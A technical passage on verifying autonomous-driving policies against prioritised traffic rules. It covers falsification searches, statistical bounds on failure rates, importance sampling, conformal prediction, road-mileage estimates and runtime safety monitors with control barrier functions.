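Chang, Xu and colleagues developed their sampler for dynamic rulebooks, in which the ranking can change during a run. Their simplest example is a car that has to cross the centre line to pass an obstacle. While the obstacle is far away, the line rule ranks first, so that the car doesn't cross too early. When the car gets within a set distance of the obstacle, avoiding it ranks first. Once the car has passed the obstacle, the obstacle rule no longer applies.

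The software cuts each run into segments, one per ranking, and gives each segment its own sampler. In the first segment of this example, the search found violations in 31.3% of runs, compared with 5.7% using a single merged rulebook.

Changing the ranking is risky in an emergency specification. If the line rule lost first place only when a pedestrian was within 15 m, it would still rank first at 17 m, when the car needs to swerve. The switching distance would also have to be longer at higher speeds and on slippery roads. A fixed order with the comparative property avoids these problems because it already fails a car that crosses the line too early.

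### 227 scenarios and two policies

The ScenicRules experiment is the largest published search with a rulebook of realistic size. Chang and colleagues used 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accident ones. Half of the common scenarios have two other vehicles, and half also have a pedestrian. The researchers selected them from 4,848 possible combinations of manoeuvres and positions by repeatedly adding the combination least like those already chosen.

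The near-accident scenarios come from collision reports published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned a one-paragraph summary of each report into a Scenic program in about 30 seconds. The programs usually needed only small corrections by hand.

The experiment used the MetaDrive simulator to test a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator. Each policy drove every scenario 30 times with different parameters, for a total of 6,810 runs per policy. At about 20 seconds a run, this would take about 38 hours per policy if the runs were done one after another. The error values below are on a scale from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (every rule broken).

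| Scenarios | Runs with a violation: rule-based | Runs with a violation: learned | Average error value: rule-based | Average error value: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

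These percentages are less alarming than they look, because a run counts as a violation if it breaks any rule, including those on lane centring and passenger comfort. They also aren't failure rates, because the sampler favours situations likely to cause violations. It adapts to each policy separately, so the two policies were tested in different situations. The learned policy's lower error values in near-accidents are therefore only weak evidence that it handles emergencies better.

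The variety of failures is more useful to an engineer. In the common scenarios with pedestrians, the learned policy broke 350 different combinations of rules. One intersection program produced two different failures. In one run, the car drove into an oncoming vehicle that was turning left. In another, it avoided the vehicle by swerving onto the wrong side of the road and out of the drivable area.

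### From a broken rule to a better path

The swerve at that intersection may have been what the priority order requires. A violation shows that something went wrong in the scene, but the driving policy may not be at fault. In the sample Scenic program, the other car follows its lane and isn't scripted to brake for the car under test.

The swerve in the second run also doesn't prove that the car in the first run could have swerved, because the two runs had different parameters. To show that the policy broke the priority order, a search has to find a path from the same start that ranks better under that order than the policy's path, as the comparative property requires. Xiao and colleagues define compliance in the same way.

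*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) turns this definition into a pass-or-fail test for a recorded path. A path that breaks no rule passes. Otherwise, an optimiser looks for a better path, and the recorded path fails if the optimiser finds one. The optimiser first tries to obey every rule. If that is impossible, it relaxes the least important class of rules, then the next, but never a class more important than any the recorded path broke.

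A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the optimiser may have missed a better path. The test also has no tolerance, which could lead to many failures in practice, according to the paper. The paper proposes adding a "provisional pass" that triggers further investigation.

Engineers could put a test like this inside the falsification loop. After each run, the program would search for a better path and return the difference in scores to the sampler. The pedestrian example shows how this would change the search:

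| Distance | What the policy does | Error value | Collision score | Best possible collision score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m | Swerves | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 m | Brakes fully in the lane | 9 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 12 m | Brakes fully at once | 9 | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| 12 m | Brakes fully but late | 9 | 150 | 105 | 45 |

The error value is 9 for all three collisions, including the one where the policy did as well as possible. A sampler guided by the gap would return to the two collisions where the policy could have done better. If the gap on the collision rule is zero, the program would compare the paths on the next rule.

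The extra search is slow. If it needed 50 alternative paths at 20 seconds each, a single situation would take about 17 minutes. It would be faster to search only for runs that broke one of the top rules, using a simple model of the car's movement, and then confirm the best alternative in the full simulator. The other road users would have to be able to react to the new path.

### Other searches, and searches that find nothing

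VerifAI's other samplers include Halton sampling, which spreads the runs evenly over the ranges and ignores the results, and cross-entropy sampling, which concentrates on buckets that have already produced failures. In seven driving scenarios, Viswanadha and colleagues found that the bandit sampler produced slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy sampling, but more varied ones. Because Halton runs approximate random ones, the researchers could also use them to put bounds on the probability of a failure, which they did not do for the guided searches.

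Hill climbing changes the parameters a little at a time and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a violation, usually as measured by the robustness value of a temporal logic formula. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) uses a bandit to decide where to attempt hill climbing. Hill climbing needs graded scores. If every collision scores 1, small changes in the parameters don't change the score once the car is certain to hit the pedestrian, so the score can't guide the search.

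Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to train the other simulated road users to provoke failures. Those road users need traffic rules too, or they may learn to ram the car.

The policy may still have a failure when any of these searches finds none. Four parameters with five buckets each give 625 combinations, and 30 runs reach fewer than 5% of them. The bandit sampler also scores each parameter separately, so it has no score for a combination such as a wet road and a pedestrian 16 to 22 m away, even if the policy fails only when both conditions hold.

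Very narrow failures are even harder to find. Suppose a policy releases its brakes only when the pedestrian first appears within one 10 cm stretch of a 30 m range. Thirty random runs have about a 10% chance of hitting that stretch, and a guided search does no better if the policy behaves normally on both sides of it. The search also can't find failures in situations that the scenario program leaves out, such as a pedestrian turning back halfway across.

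### How far to trust a simulated crash

A counterexample found in a simulator is evidence about the real car only if the simulator is accurate, and small errors matter most just before an impact. At 17 m, full braking leads to an impact at 5 m/s. The table shows how this result changes if the simulator models the brakes slightly inaccurately.

| Error in the simulator | Simulated impact speed |
|---|---|
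| None | 5 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.1 s too late | 7 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.1 s too early | 1 m/s |
| Braking of 9 m/s² instead of 8 | 0 (the car just stops in time) |

The runs by Viswanadha and colleagues lasted up to 300 time steps, or about 30 seconds, so each step was roughly a tenth of a second. A car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m in one step, so a simulator that checks for contact only once per step can miss a brief touch or misjudge the speed at impact.

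Their rule counted a violation whenever the centre of the car came within 5 m of the centre of another vehicle, even without contact. This is a reasonable warning of a near-collision from behind, but two cars passing normally in neighbouring lanes would also break the rule. Applied to the pedestrian, it would count both the collision and the successful swerve as violations, because the swerve leaves only 2 m between centres.

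ScenicRules detects actual overlap between road users and scores collisions by kinetic energy, which requires the simulator to calculate what happens after contact. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 5 m/s. If the two move on together, the car's loss and the pedestrian's gain in kinetic energy add up to about 2,600 J. If the pedestrian bounces off with no energy lost, the sum is about 6,800 J. The same impact can score more than twice as much in one simulator as in another. Scoring the speed just before contact avoids this problem.

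Chang and colleagues don't compare MetaDrive's braking or collisions with real ones, and the ScenicRules guide gives no accuracy figures for the simulators it supports. A manufacturer would have to gather that evidence on a test track. It could then rerun each pair of paths, varying the grip and brake delay within the measured uncertainty, and keep only the pairs in which the better path stays better.

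Some pairs would easily pass this check, such as the one at 12 m, where braking beats holding speed whatever the grip. Others depend on one measurement. At 17 m, swerving at constant speed avoids the pedestrian only if the real car can accelerate sideways at about 5.8 m/s². If it can't, the car hits the pedestrian at nearly full speed, and braking would have been better. A policy that uses cameras adds another uncertainty, since it may fail in a simulator only because the images look artificial.

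### Asking a model which rule should win

Some driving policies build on language models, so a tester can ask the model directly which rule has priority. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 70,000 multiple-choice questions from the traffic rules of five countries. Questions at the hardest level involve conflicts, where one rule requires an action that another forbids. Each question comes with four images of a simulated scene and four possible answers.

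The best of the 14 models, GPT-5 pro, answered 44.2% of the conflict questions correctly, and 47.4% when it received a written description instead of images. Random guessing would score 25%. Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample of questions from all levels. Training on the benchmark's own questions raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 35% to 60%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

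The answers marked as correct also call for some caution. *Supplementary Material for DriveCombo*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, bases them on a single order, with pedestrian safety first, then making way for emergency vehicles, instructions from people directing traffic, traffic lights, signs and road markings. The legal sources cited for this order are Chinese, although the questions cover five countries. A language model wrote the questions, three models approved them, and people checked only a 5% sample of those accepted. The three models were also among those tested, and each got more than half of the conflict questions wrong.

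Even a perfect score on the questions would not show how a model drives. A model can pick "avoid the pedestrian" from a list and still brake too late, and none of the questions involves a choice between impacts at 10 and 15 m/s. Ma and colleagues also tested two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, on 15 short routes based on their scenarios. UniAD's driving score was 27.6, compared with 45.8 on an existing benchmark, and VAD's fell by a similar amount. These scores combine several aspects of driving, so they don't show whether either model put the right rule first.

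## What a number of clean runs proves

If testers draw scenarios at random from a fixed distribution and the policy passes in all of them, a short formula gives an upper limit on how often it breaks the priority order. A guided search that finds no violations doesn't show how rare they are. Like falsification, random testing works for a policy of any size. Marzari and colleagues class such results as probabilistic rather than formal guarantees.

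### The bound on the failure rate

Let *p* be the share of runs in which the policy breaks its specification. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, testers reject every value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The values that remain satisfy

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
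|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Reaching a limit of exactly one in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean runs. At 20 seconds a run, as in the ScenicRules experiment, one computer would need about a week to complete them.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above one in 10,000, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns would come out clean. The probability that the policy is safe may be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on what the testers believed before they started.

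If some runs fail, testers can use a more general formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *CORE-RL* (2026) applies to black-box policies. One failure in 30,000 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. With one failure, testers would need about 47,400 runs to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. They have to fix the number of runs in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

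The runs must also be independent and come from the same distribution. *CORE-RL* therefore draws a new starting state and new random noise for every run. Cutting one ten-minute drive into 600 one-second pieces doesn't produce 600 independent runs, since the pieces share the same road, weather and traffic. Runs from a guided search aren't independent either, because each one depends on the results of earlier runs.

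A run is clean if the car had no manoeuvre available that was better under the priority order than the one it chose, even if it hit something. If the checker can't decide, testers should count the run as a failure so that the limit on the violation rate stays valid. The checker may also miss some better manoeuvres. If it finds only 80% of the violations, testers have to divide the limit by 0.8, which raises it from one in 10,000 to 1.25 in 10,000.

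### One policy, one distribution, one simulator

The limit applies to one version of the policy, in scenarios from one distribution, in one simulator. The failure rate can be very different under another distribution. Suppose a policy fails in one of every 200 runs on wet roads and never fails on dry ones. If 2% of the simulated roads are wet, it fails once in 10,000 runs. In a city where roads are wet 10% of the time, it fails five times as often.

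Simulator errors are harder to correct for. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to add many simulated trials to a few real ones and still make valid claims about the real robot. To see the difficulty with a crude method, suppose engineers stage 60 randomly chosen scenes on a test track, repeat them in the simulator and get the same pass-or-fail result each time. By the formula above, the track and the simulator could still disagree in up to 4.9% of scenes. The real failure rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the disagreement rate, so the upper limit on the real car's failure rate is about 5%, even after a million clean simulated runs. Better statistical methods can use the real trials more efficiently, but they still need them.

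### Why emergencies vanish in the total

Suppose a collision is unavoidable in one of every 10,000 runs. A campaign of 30,000 runs then contains about three such cases. If the policy handles all three correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in such cases is 63%.

The limit on the overall failure rate does not show whether a policy chooses correctly in unavoidable collisions. A policy that drives perfectly in ordinary traffic but chooses wrongly in every unavoidable collision has an overall failure rate of one in 10,000, the rate the campaign was supposed to rule out. It would still pass about 5% of campaigns, because that many would happen to contain no such scene. A policy that chooses wrongly in half of these scenes would pass 22% of campaigns.

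Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate in these scenes is below 1% takes 299 clean runs that each contain such a scene. Collecting that many by chance would take about three million ordinary runs, or nearly two years on one computer.

### Sampling the rare scenes directly

The simplest remedy is to generate only unavoidable-collision scenes, so that the 299 runs take less than two hours. If one scene in 10,000 is of this kind, a 1% limit on the conditional failure rate means that the policy makes a wrong choice in an unavoidable collision at most once in a million scenes overall. That limit is proportional to the frequency of these scenes, so if they are ten times as common as the engineers think, it rises to one in 100,000.

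The generator also has to produce scenes in the proportions found in real emergencies. Rain and darkness are probably more common in emergencies than in driving as a whole, so a generator that copies everyday conditions would produce too few rainy and dark scenes.

Starting a run in the middle of an emergency also leaves out whether the policy would have driven itself there. A reckless policy might be travelling at 15 m/s with a pedestrian 12 m ahead much more often than a cautious one. The two could have the same failure rate in the generated scenes but very different records on the road. Testers therefore need separate evidence of how often each policy gets into such scenes.

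### Importance sampling

Importance sampling includes ordinary and rare scenes in one campaign, but makes the rare ones more frequent and corrects for this by weighting each failure. If *P*(*x*) is the real probability of scene *x* and *Q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, a failure in scene *x* has weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

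Suppose testers make half of 1,000 runs unavoidable-collision scenes, although the real share is one in 10,000. Each of these runs has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the policy makes the wrong choice in ten of them and in none of the others, the estimate is

10 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.000002,

or two in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to produce ten such failures.

Importance sampling works only if the test distribution includes every kind of scene in which the policy can fail, a condition set out in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025). In practice, those scenes must also come up often enough to be sampled. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when the test distribution covers the real one poorly. If a pedestrian turns back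 halfway across in only 0.1% of test runs, 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of containing no such case, and the estimate then omits that kind of failure. If one case does appear and the policy fails, its large weight may dominate the estimate.

If a campaign finds no failures, the estimated failure rate and its measured spread are both zero, which looks like perfect certainty. The 3/*n* rule does not apply here because the runs have different weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of runs, which bounds both the error and the probability that the error exceeds that bound.

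### Nine collisions that random testing missed

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck's planner that selects paths by a hierarchy of rules. In the simulated scene, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors shift where the truck perceives it to be. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary random runs, which limits its collision rate in this scene to about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

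The researchers then trained a diffusion model to generate perception errors that bring the two vehicles closer together. The truck had nine collisions in 300 runs with these errors. The researchers classed four as unavoidable, because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², and the other five as failures of the planner. Braking late can raise the required braking above 7 m/s², so the planner may be partly responsible for some of those four collisions.

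Nine collisions in 300 runs is 3%, but this isn't the truck's collision rate, because the model produces harmful errors disproportionately often. Estimating the real rate would require weights that depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. Warner and colleagues assumed that the typical error along the road is 1 m plus 2 cm for every metre of distance. They intended this as an upper limit on a real sensor's error, which is reasonable for finding failures but would distort a rate. Their model also draws the error separately at each time step, whereas a real sensor may misplace a vehicle in the same direction for a second or more.

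A second search method, which used reinforcement learning to choose the errors, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs but tended to repeat one pattern. Importance sampling based on these errors would miss most other ways for the truck to fail, so a method that finds many failures can still be a poor basis for estimating how common failures are.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. Suppose one run in ten brings the car within 3 s of a collision. One in ten of those gets within 2 s, one in ten of those within 1 s, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. The probability of a collision in a run is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

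Testers save the simulator's state whenever a run reaches a stage and start many new runs from the saved states. With 1,000 runs at each of the four stages, about 100 from each stage reach the next, enough to roughly estimate each probability. Without splitting, the same 4,000 runs would have a 33% chance of producing at least one collision.

The simulator must be able to restore the complete saved state, including any memory that the network keeps of earlier images. Something after the restart must also be random, such as the policy's choices or the movements of other road users, or every copy will repeat the same run. The stages must also be ones that runs usually pass through before the failure. If a policy suddenly swerves towards a person on the pavement, there may be no sign of danger until the last moment, so few of the saved states would lead to that failure and the estimate could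 be far too low.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines a related staged approach with importance sampling. In its numerical examples, the method accurately estimates failure probabilities from one in 100 down to one in 100,000.

### Policies that choose at random

Suppose a policy samples its actions at random and makes the wrong choice in 1% of runs of some scene. Testers who run that scene 30 times have only a 26% chance of seeing the mistake, and they need 299 runs for a 95% chance. Any claim about one particular scene, such as a reconstruction of a real crash, therefore requires repeated runs of that scene.

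A claim about scenes in general needs many scenes as well. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that the policy has an error rate above 1% in no more than 1% of scenes. If this is false, a randomly chosen scene passes *m* draws with a probability of at most

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99^*m*.

Raising this to the power of the number of scenes gives the chance that every scene passes. To bring it down to 5%, the manufacturer can choose between many scenes and many draws:

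| Draws per scene | Scenes needed | Total runs, all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,956 | 29,956 |
| 30 | 1,150 | 34,500 |
| 299 | 314 | 93,886 |

If new scenes are easy to get, one draw in each is the most efficient option. Repeated draws are useful when scenes are scarce because they come from crash reports or take time to build. They also help after a failure, by showing whether the policy fails in that scene always or only occasionally. A consistent failure might come from a gap in the training data, while an occasional one might disappear if the car always took its highest-ranked path.

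The calculation in the table works only if every run is clean. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that also allows for failures. The method first uses the repeated runs in each sampled scene to calculate a lower limit on the policy's success rate there. It then combines these limits into a lower limit on the probability that the policy will reach a required success rate in a new scene. The result accounts for the limited number of both scenes and runs per scene.

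In the simplest example, an agent has to take five steps and may slip at each one. The probability of slipping varies from scene to scene, and the true value is easy to calculate. With 250 scenes and 1,000 runs in each, the method's 99%-confidence limit stayed valid and close to the true value. The number of runs needed doesn't grow with the complexity of the policy or its inputs, which is a major advantage over proofs based on the policy's weights. The new scene must still come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

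*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) shows why the distinction between scenes and draws matters. It scores a robot's recorded runs against rules written in signal temporal logic, and is designed for regulators who can watch the robot but not inspect its software. The first test ran a policy that plays the racing game Mario Kart 100 times on one track under fixed conditions, which gives 100 draws from a single scene. After retraining, the policy obeyed the rule about staying on the track in 99 of the 100 runs. That result limits its violation rate to about 4.7% on that track but doesn't bound the rate on any other track.

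ROVER isn't designed to check a strict priority order, because the regulator weights each rule by importance and the safety score is a weighted sum. Sakano and colleagues leave coverage and rare events outside the method's scope.

### Conformal prediction for violation scores

A failure rate counts every violation equally, but a manufacturer may also want a bound on how bad the next one could be. Conformal prediction provides one with very few assumptions. Suppose testers record 99 emergency runs, calculate how far the policy's collision score was above the best achievable one in each, and sort these gaps from smallest to largest. If a new run's gap is equally likely to land in each of the 100 possible positions in this list, it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th.

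For example, if the 90th gap is 12, the policy's score with the pedestrian 12 m ahead would probably be at most 105 + 12 = 117. A score of 117 corresponds to an impact at 10.8 m/s instead of the unavoidable 10.2 m/s.

For *n* runs and an accepted miss rate *η*, the limit is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *η*) rounded up. If *k* is larger than *n*, the method gives no finite limit. A 99.9% guarantee therefore requires at least 999 runs.

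The guarantee is an average over all the sets of runs the testers might have recorded. On average, the largest of 99 gaps will cover the next run with 99% probability, but the gaps in this particular set may be unusually small by chance. With 95% confidence, the earlier formula shows only that at most 3% of runs will have a gap above the largest one recorded.

Conformal prediction also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the recorded runs and the new run were equally likely to occur in any order. Moving the car to a city with different traffic breaks this assumption, and so does calibrating the limit in ordinary driving and then applying it to emergencies. If emergencies make up one scene in 10,000, a 90% guarantee over all scenes can hold even if the limit is wrong in every emergency.

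In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) applied conformal prediction to the distance between the car and other road users. They used 300 recorded driving sessions from nuPlan and an existing planner that generates several paths and picks one. For each chosen path, they predicted the smallest clearance over the next 4 s and compared it with the clearance measured against the road users' actual movements. They then used conformal prediction to convert the errors into a correction to subtract from future predictions.

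| | One predicted future | Average of the worst predicted futures |
|---|---|---|
| Correction subtracted | 1.43 m | 0.03 m |
| Paths with a guaranteed clearance of zero or more | 68.7% | 87.3% |

The guaranteed clearance was meant to hold in 90% of sessions, and it held in 93.3% to 96.7%. Better predictions let the planner certify more paths, but the guarantee would have been valid with poor predictions too. Chang and Ahmed calibrated the prediction errors for the path the planner selected. This matters because a planner that picks the path with the best predicted clearance tends to pick one whose clearance is overestimated.

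The study shows that the method works on realistic driving data. But a 10% miss rate is far too high for avoiding people, and 300 sessions can't support a 99.9% guarantee. Clearance is also only one rule, and to check a priority order, engineers would have to calibrate the gap on each important rule, using emergency scenes.

Some versions of conformal prediction allow for a change in conditions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes one that widens the limit according to how much the new distribution may differ from the old. Engineers must specify that difference in advance, so the safety case would need evidence for it.

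### Billions of test kilometres

Testing on real roads avoids the simulator but runs into the rarity of serious crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated the distances from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Distance | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human one, with no deaths during the test | 275 million miles (440 million km) | 12.5 years |
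| The estimated death rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion miles (14 billion km) | 400 years |
| The death rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles (18 billion km) | About 500 years |

The 275 million miles come from the same formula as the 30,000 clean runs. The last distance gives the test an 80% chance of success, and 5 billion miles would be enough for a 50% chance.

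Other estimates are of a similar size. Ghalan and colleagues cite 6.62 billion km as the distance needed to show an improvement on motorways where one fatal accident happens every 662 million km. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates of 5 billion miles from Volvo to show a 50% improvement and 30 billion from Mobileye to show a 99.9% one. It criticises such models for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism matters little for RAND's 5 billion miles, because a fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance and Kalra and Paddock recommend the normal distribution when there are more than 30.

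Injuries and minor crashes are much easier to measure. It takes 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that the rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate. A fleet of 10,000 cars instead of 100 would drive the 11 billion miles in about five years, but the cars would already be in public use by then.

None of these distances would show that a policy follows a priority order. A policy could have a low death rate because it avoids emergencies, and it might still choose the worst manoeuvre whenever a collision was unavoidable.

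### What retraining does to the evidence

Manufacturers have to renew these bounds, like proofs from the weights, after every retraining, because even a small change to the network can alter its behaviour in scenes the engineers weren't trying to affect. Chang and Ahmed require the whole process of generating, predicting and selecting paths to stay the same after calibration. Ghalan and colleagues point out that changing a single parameter means running the whole simulation campaign again. Repeating the simulations may take a week of computing, but a fleet that takes five years to collect its miles will probably receive many updates in that time.

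ROVER's results show why the old figures can't simply carry over. After the first test, the designers increased the penalties for speeding and leaving the track. The policy then obeyed the speed limit in 83% of runs, up from 30%. It also obeyed a rule against accelerating in sharp turns more often (95% of runs, up from 87%), but the average severity of the remaining violations of that rule rose from 1.56 to 2.13. There were only five violations, compared with 13 before, so the milder ones may just have disappeared. Anyone relying on the old average would still have underestimated how severe a typical violation had become.

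A clean record is weaker evidence when it is selected from tests of several versions. Suppose a manufacturer trains 20 versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, and tests each in 30,000 new runs. Any one version has about a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the manufacturer releases that version and reports only its test, that record does not justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%, the manufacturer would have to require about 60,000 clean runs from each version.

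Clean runs prove less when the scenes are reused, because engineers who fix each failure and test again are training the policy to pass those scenes. A manufacturer can use old scenes to check that earlier failures haven't returned, but to set a new bound on the failure rate it needs scenes that played no part in developing the policy. The safety case should also state how many versions the manufacturer tested and when it decided on the number of runs.

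## Enforcing the order while driving

Proofs and test results about a driving policy apply only to the version that engineers checked, so retraining the policy invalidates most of them. A runtime monitor avoids part of this problem. It is a separate, simpler component that accepts, corrects or replaces each action the network proposes. If engineers can prove that the monitor never lets a dangerous action through, the proof applies to a network of any size and still holds after every update to the network.

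### Switching to a fallback controller

The simplest monitor relies on a fallback controller, an ordinary program that engineers can analyse by hand. In the pedestrian example, the fallback could be full braking in the lane, which stops the car from 15 m/s in 18.6 m. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second. Before passing on a proposal, it calculates where the car will be 0.1 s later and whether the fallback could still stop it in time from there. If the network proposes holding speed, the car covers 1.5 m in that time, so the monitor accepts the proposal only if the pedestrian is at least 20.1 m away. At shorter distances it rejects the proposal and brakes.

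At the start of the drive, the fallback can stop the car, and the monitor accepts only actions after which the fallback can still do so. The fallback can therefore stop the car at any point in the drive, whatever the network proposes. This proof requires a model of the car and its brakes, but not the network's weights.

However, the monitor enforces only the top rule in the order. Suppose the pedestrian is 40 m ahead and the network proposes crossing the double line, although the car has enough room to stop. Crossing causes no collision, so a monitor that checks only for collisions lets the car break a traffic rule unnecessarily. To enforce the whole order, a monitor has to compare the proposal with the alternatives.

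### Control barrier functions

Switching to full braking is abrupt. Control barrier functions allow smaller corrections. Engineers choose a function *b* of the car's situation that is zero or more as long as the car can stay safe, and the monitor accepts an action only if

*ḃ* + *kb* ≥ 0,

where *ḃ* is the rate at which *b* changes under that action and *k* is a positive constant. If *b* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. So if *b* starts at zero or above and every action satisfies the inequality, *b* never becomes negative.

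For the pedestrian, *b* can be the distance that would be left over after a full stop:

*b* = *D* − *v*²/16,

where *D* is the distance to the pedestrian when the command takes effect and *v* is the car's speed at that moment. While the car brakes at *u*, *D* shrinks at the rate *v* and the stopping distance shrinks at the rate *vu*/8. The inequality then becomes

*u* ≥ 8(1 − *kb*/*v*).

The table shows the braking that this requires at 15 m/s with *k* = 1 per second.

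| Distance to the pedestrian | Spare distance *b* | Required braking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21.4 m | None |
| 30 m | 11.4 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.4 m | 7.2 m/s² |
| 17 m | −1.6 m | 8.8 m/s² (impossible) |
| 12 m | −6.6 m | 11.5 m/s² (impossible) |

If the network outputs braking of 1 m/s² when the pedestrian is 30 m ahead, the monitor raises it to 1.9 m/s², but it does not change an output of 3 m/s². The constant *k* determines how early the corrections begin. For a car holding its speed, they begin 33.6 m from the pedestrian with *k* = 1 and 23.6 m away with *k* = 3, and the later start requires harder braking.

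When steering and several road users are involved, a computer has to find the permitted action closest to the desired one. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* does this with a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, which its code usually solved in less than 0.01 s. The method needs a smooth formula for the distance between vehicles, but the distance between two rectangles isn't smooth because it may run from corner to corner, corner to edge or edge to edge. The researchers therefore cover each vehicle with overlapping disks. These stick out beyond the bodywork, so the method may reject a gap that the car could fit through.

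The program also keeps each command constant until the next time step, but the mathematical guarantee requires the inequality to hold at every moment. A proof for a real car would need an extra margin to cover the time between steps.

### Checking that an escape remains

A fixed braking distance is not enough in moving traffic, because whether the car can escape depends on what everyone else does. Benciolini, Fink and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving*, therefore check for an escape again at every step. Their proposals come from a conventional planner, but the same check could be applied to a neural network's proposals. It works as follows:

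1. The planner proposes an efficient action and tolerates a small probability of collision at each future step.
2. The program predicts the situation 0.1 s later and checks whether a plan exists from there that avoids everything the other road users could do within assumed limits.
3. If such a plan exists, the car carries out the proposed action. If not, the program calculates a collision-free plan from the present situation. One should exist, because the previous check passed.
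4. If somebody has moved outside the assumed limits, there may be no collision-free plan. The program then chooses the plan with the lowest probability of collision.

Checking only that an escape exists is quicker than calculating and storing a complete backup path at every step, as older methods do. In a recorded motorway scene with an overtaking car, the check took 3.9 ms per step on average, compared with 12.3 ms for an older method. In a second scene, with more vehicles, the averages were 10.2 ms and 23.1 ms.

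The second scene also shows how a stored backup can fail. The traffic ahead braked harder than the program had assumed, and after 2 s no collision-free plan remained. The older method followed its stored path and braked in the middle of the lane, although the predictions behind that path had just proved wrong. The newer method braked and steered left, as several human drivers did in the recording. This is encouraging, but Benciolini and colleagues tested only these two scenes. They compared the methods by computing time and a driving cost, and neither measures how badly anyone would have been hurt.

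### When no action passes

At 17 m and 12 m, the barrier function in the table requires harder braking than the tyres allow. No available action satisfies this constraint, so the optimisation problem has no solution, and the engineers have to specify what the car does next.

Braking as hard as possible, the obvious choice, is correct at 12 m, where the car can't avoid the pedestrian. At 17 m, it leads to an impact at 5 m/s, although the car could swerve into the empty lane. If the network had proposed the swerve, the monitor would have overridden the right manoeuvre and caused the collision, because the barrier function counts only stopping in the lane as safe.

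Choosing the lowest probability of collision can also go wrong, because it ignores severity. Suppose the car estimates that the pedestrian is 14 m ahead, with a 10% chance that they are just far enough away for it to steer around them. If the car steers as hard as possible and uses the remaining grip to brake, it has a 90% chance of colliding at about 12 m/s. If it brakes fully, it is certain to collide, but at about 8.5 m/s. Steering is less likely to end in a collision, but its average collision score is about 136, compared with 73 for braking.

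Benciolini and colleagues recognise this problem. They compare a path with a 40% chance of a collision of 10% severity to one with a 30% chance and 20% severity, and say the second is not obviously preferable. They suggest a cost function that includes severity and describe balancing probability against severity as both an ethical and a technical question.

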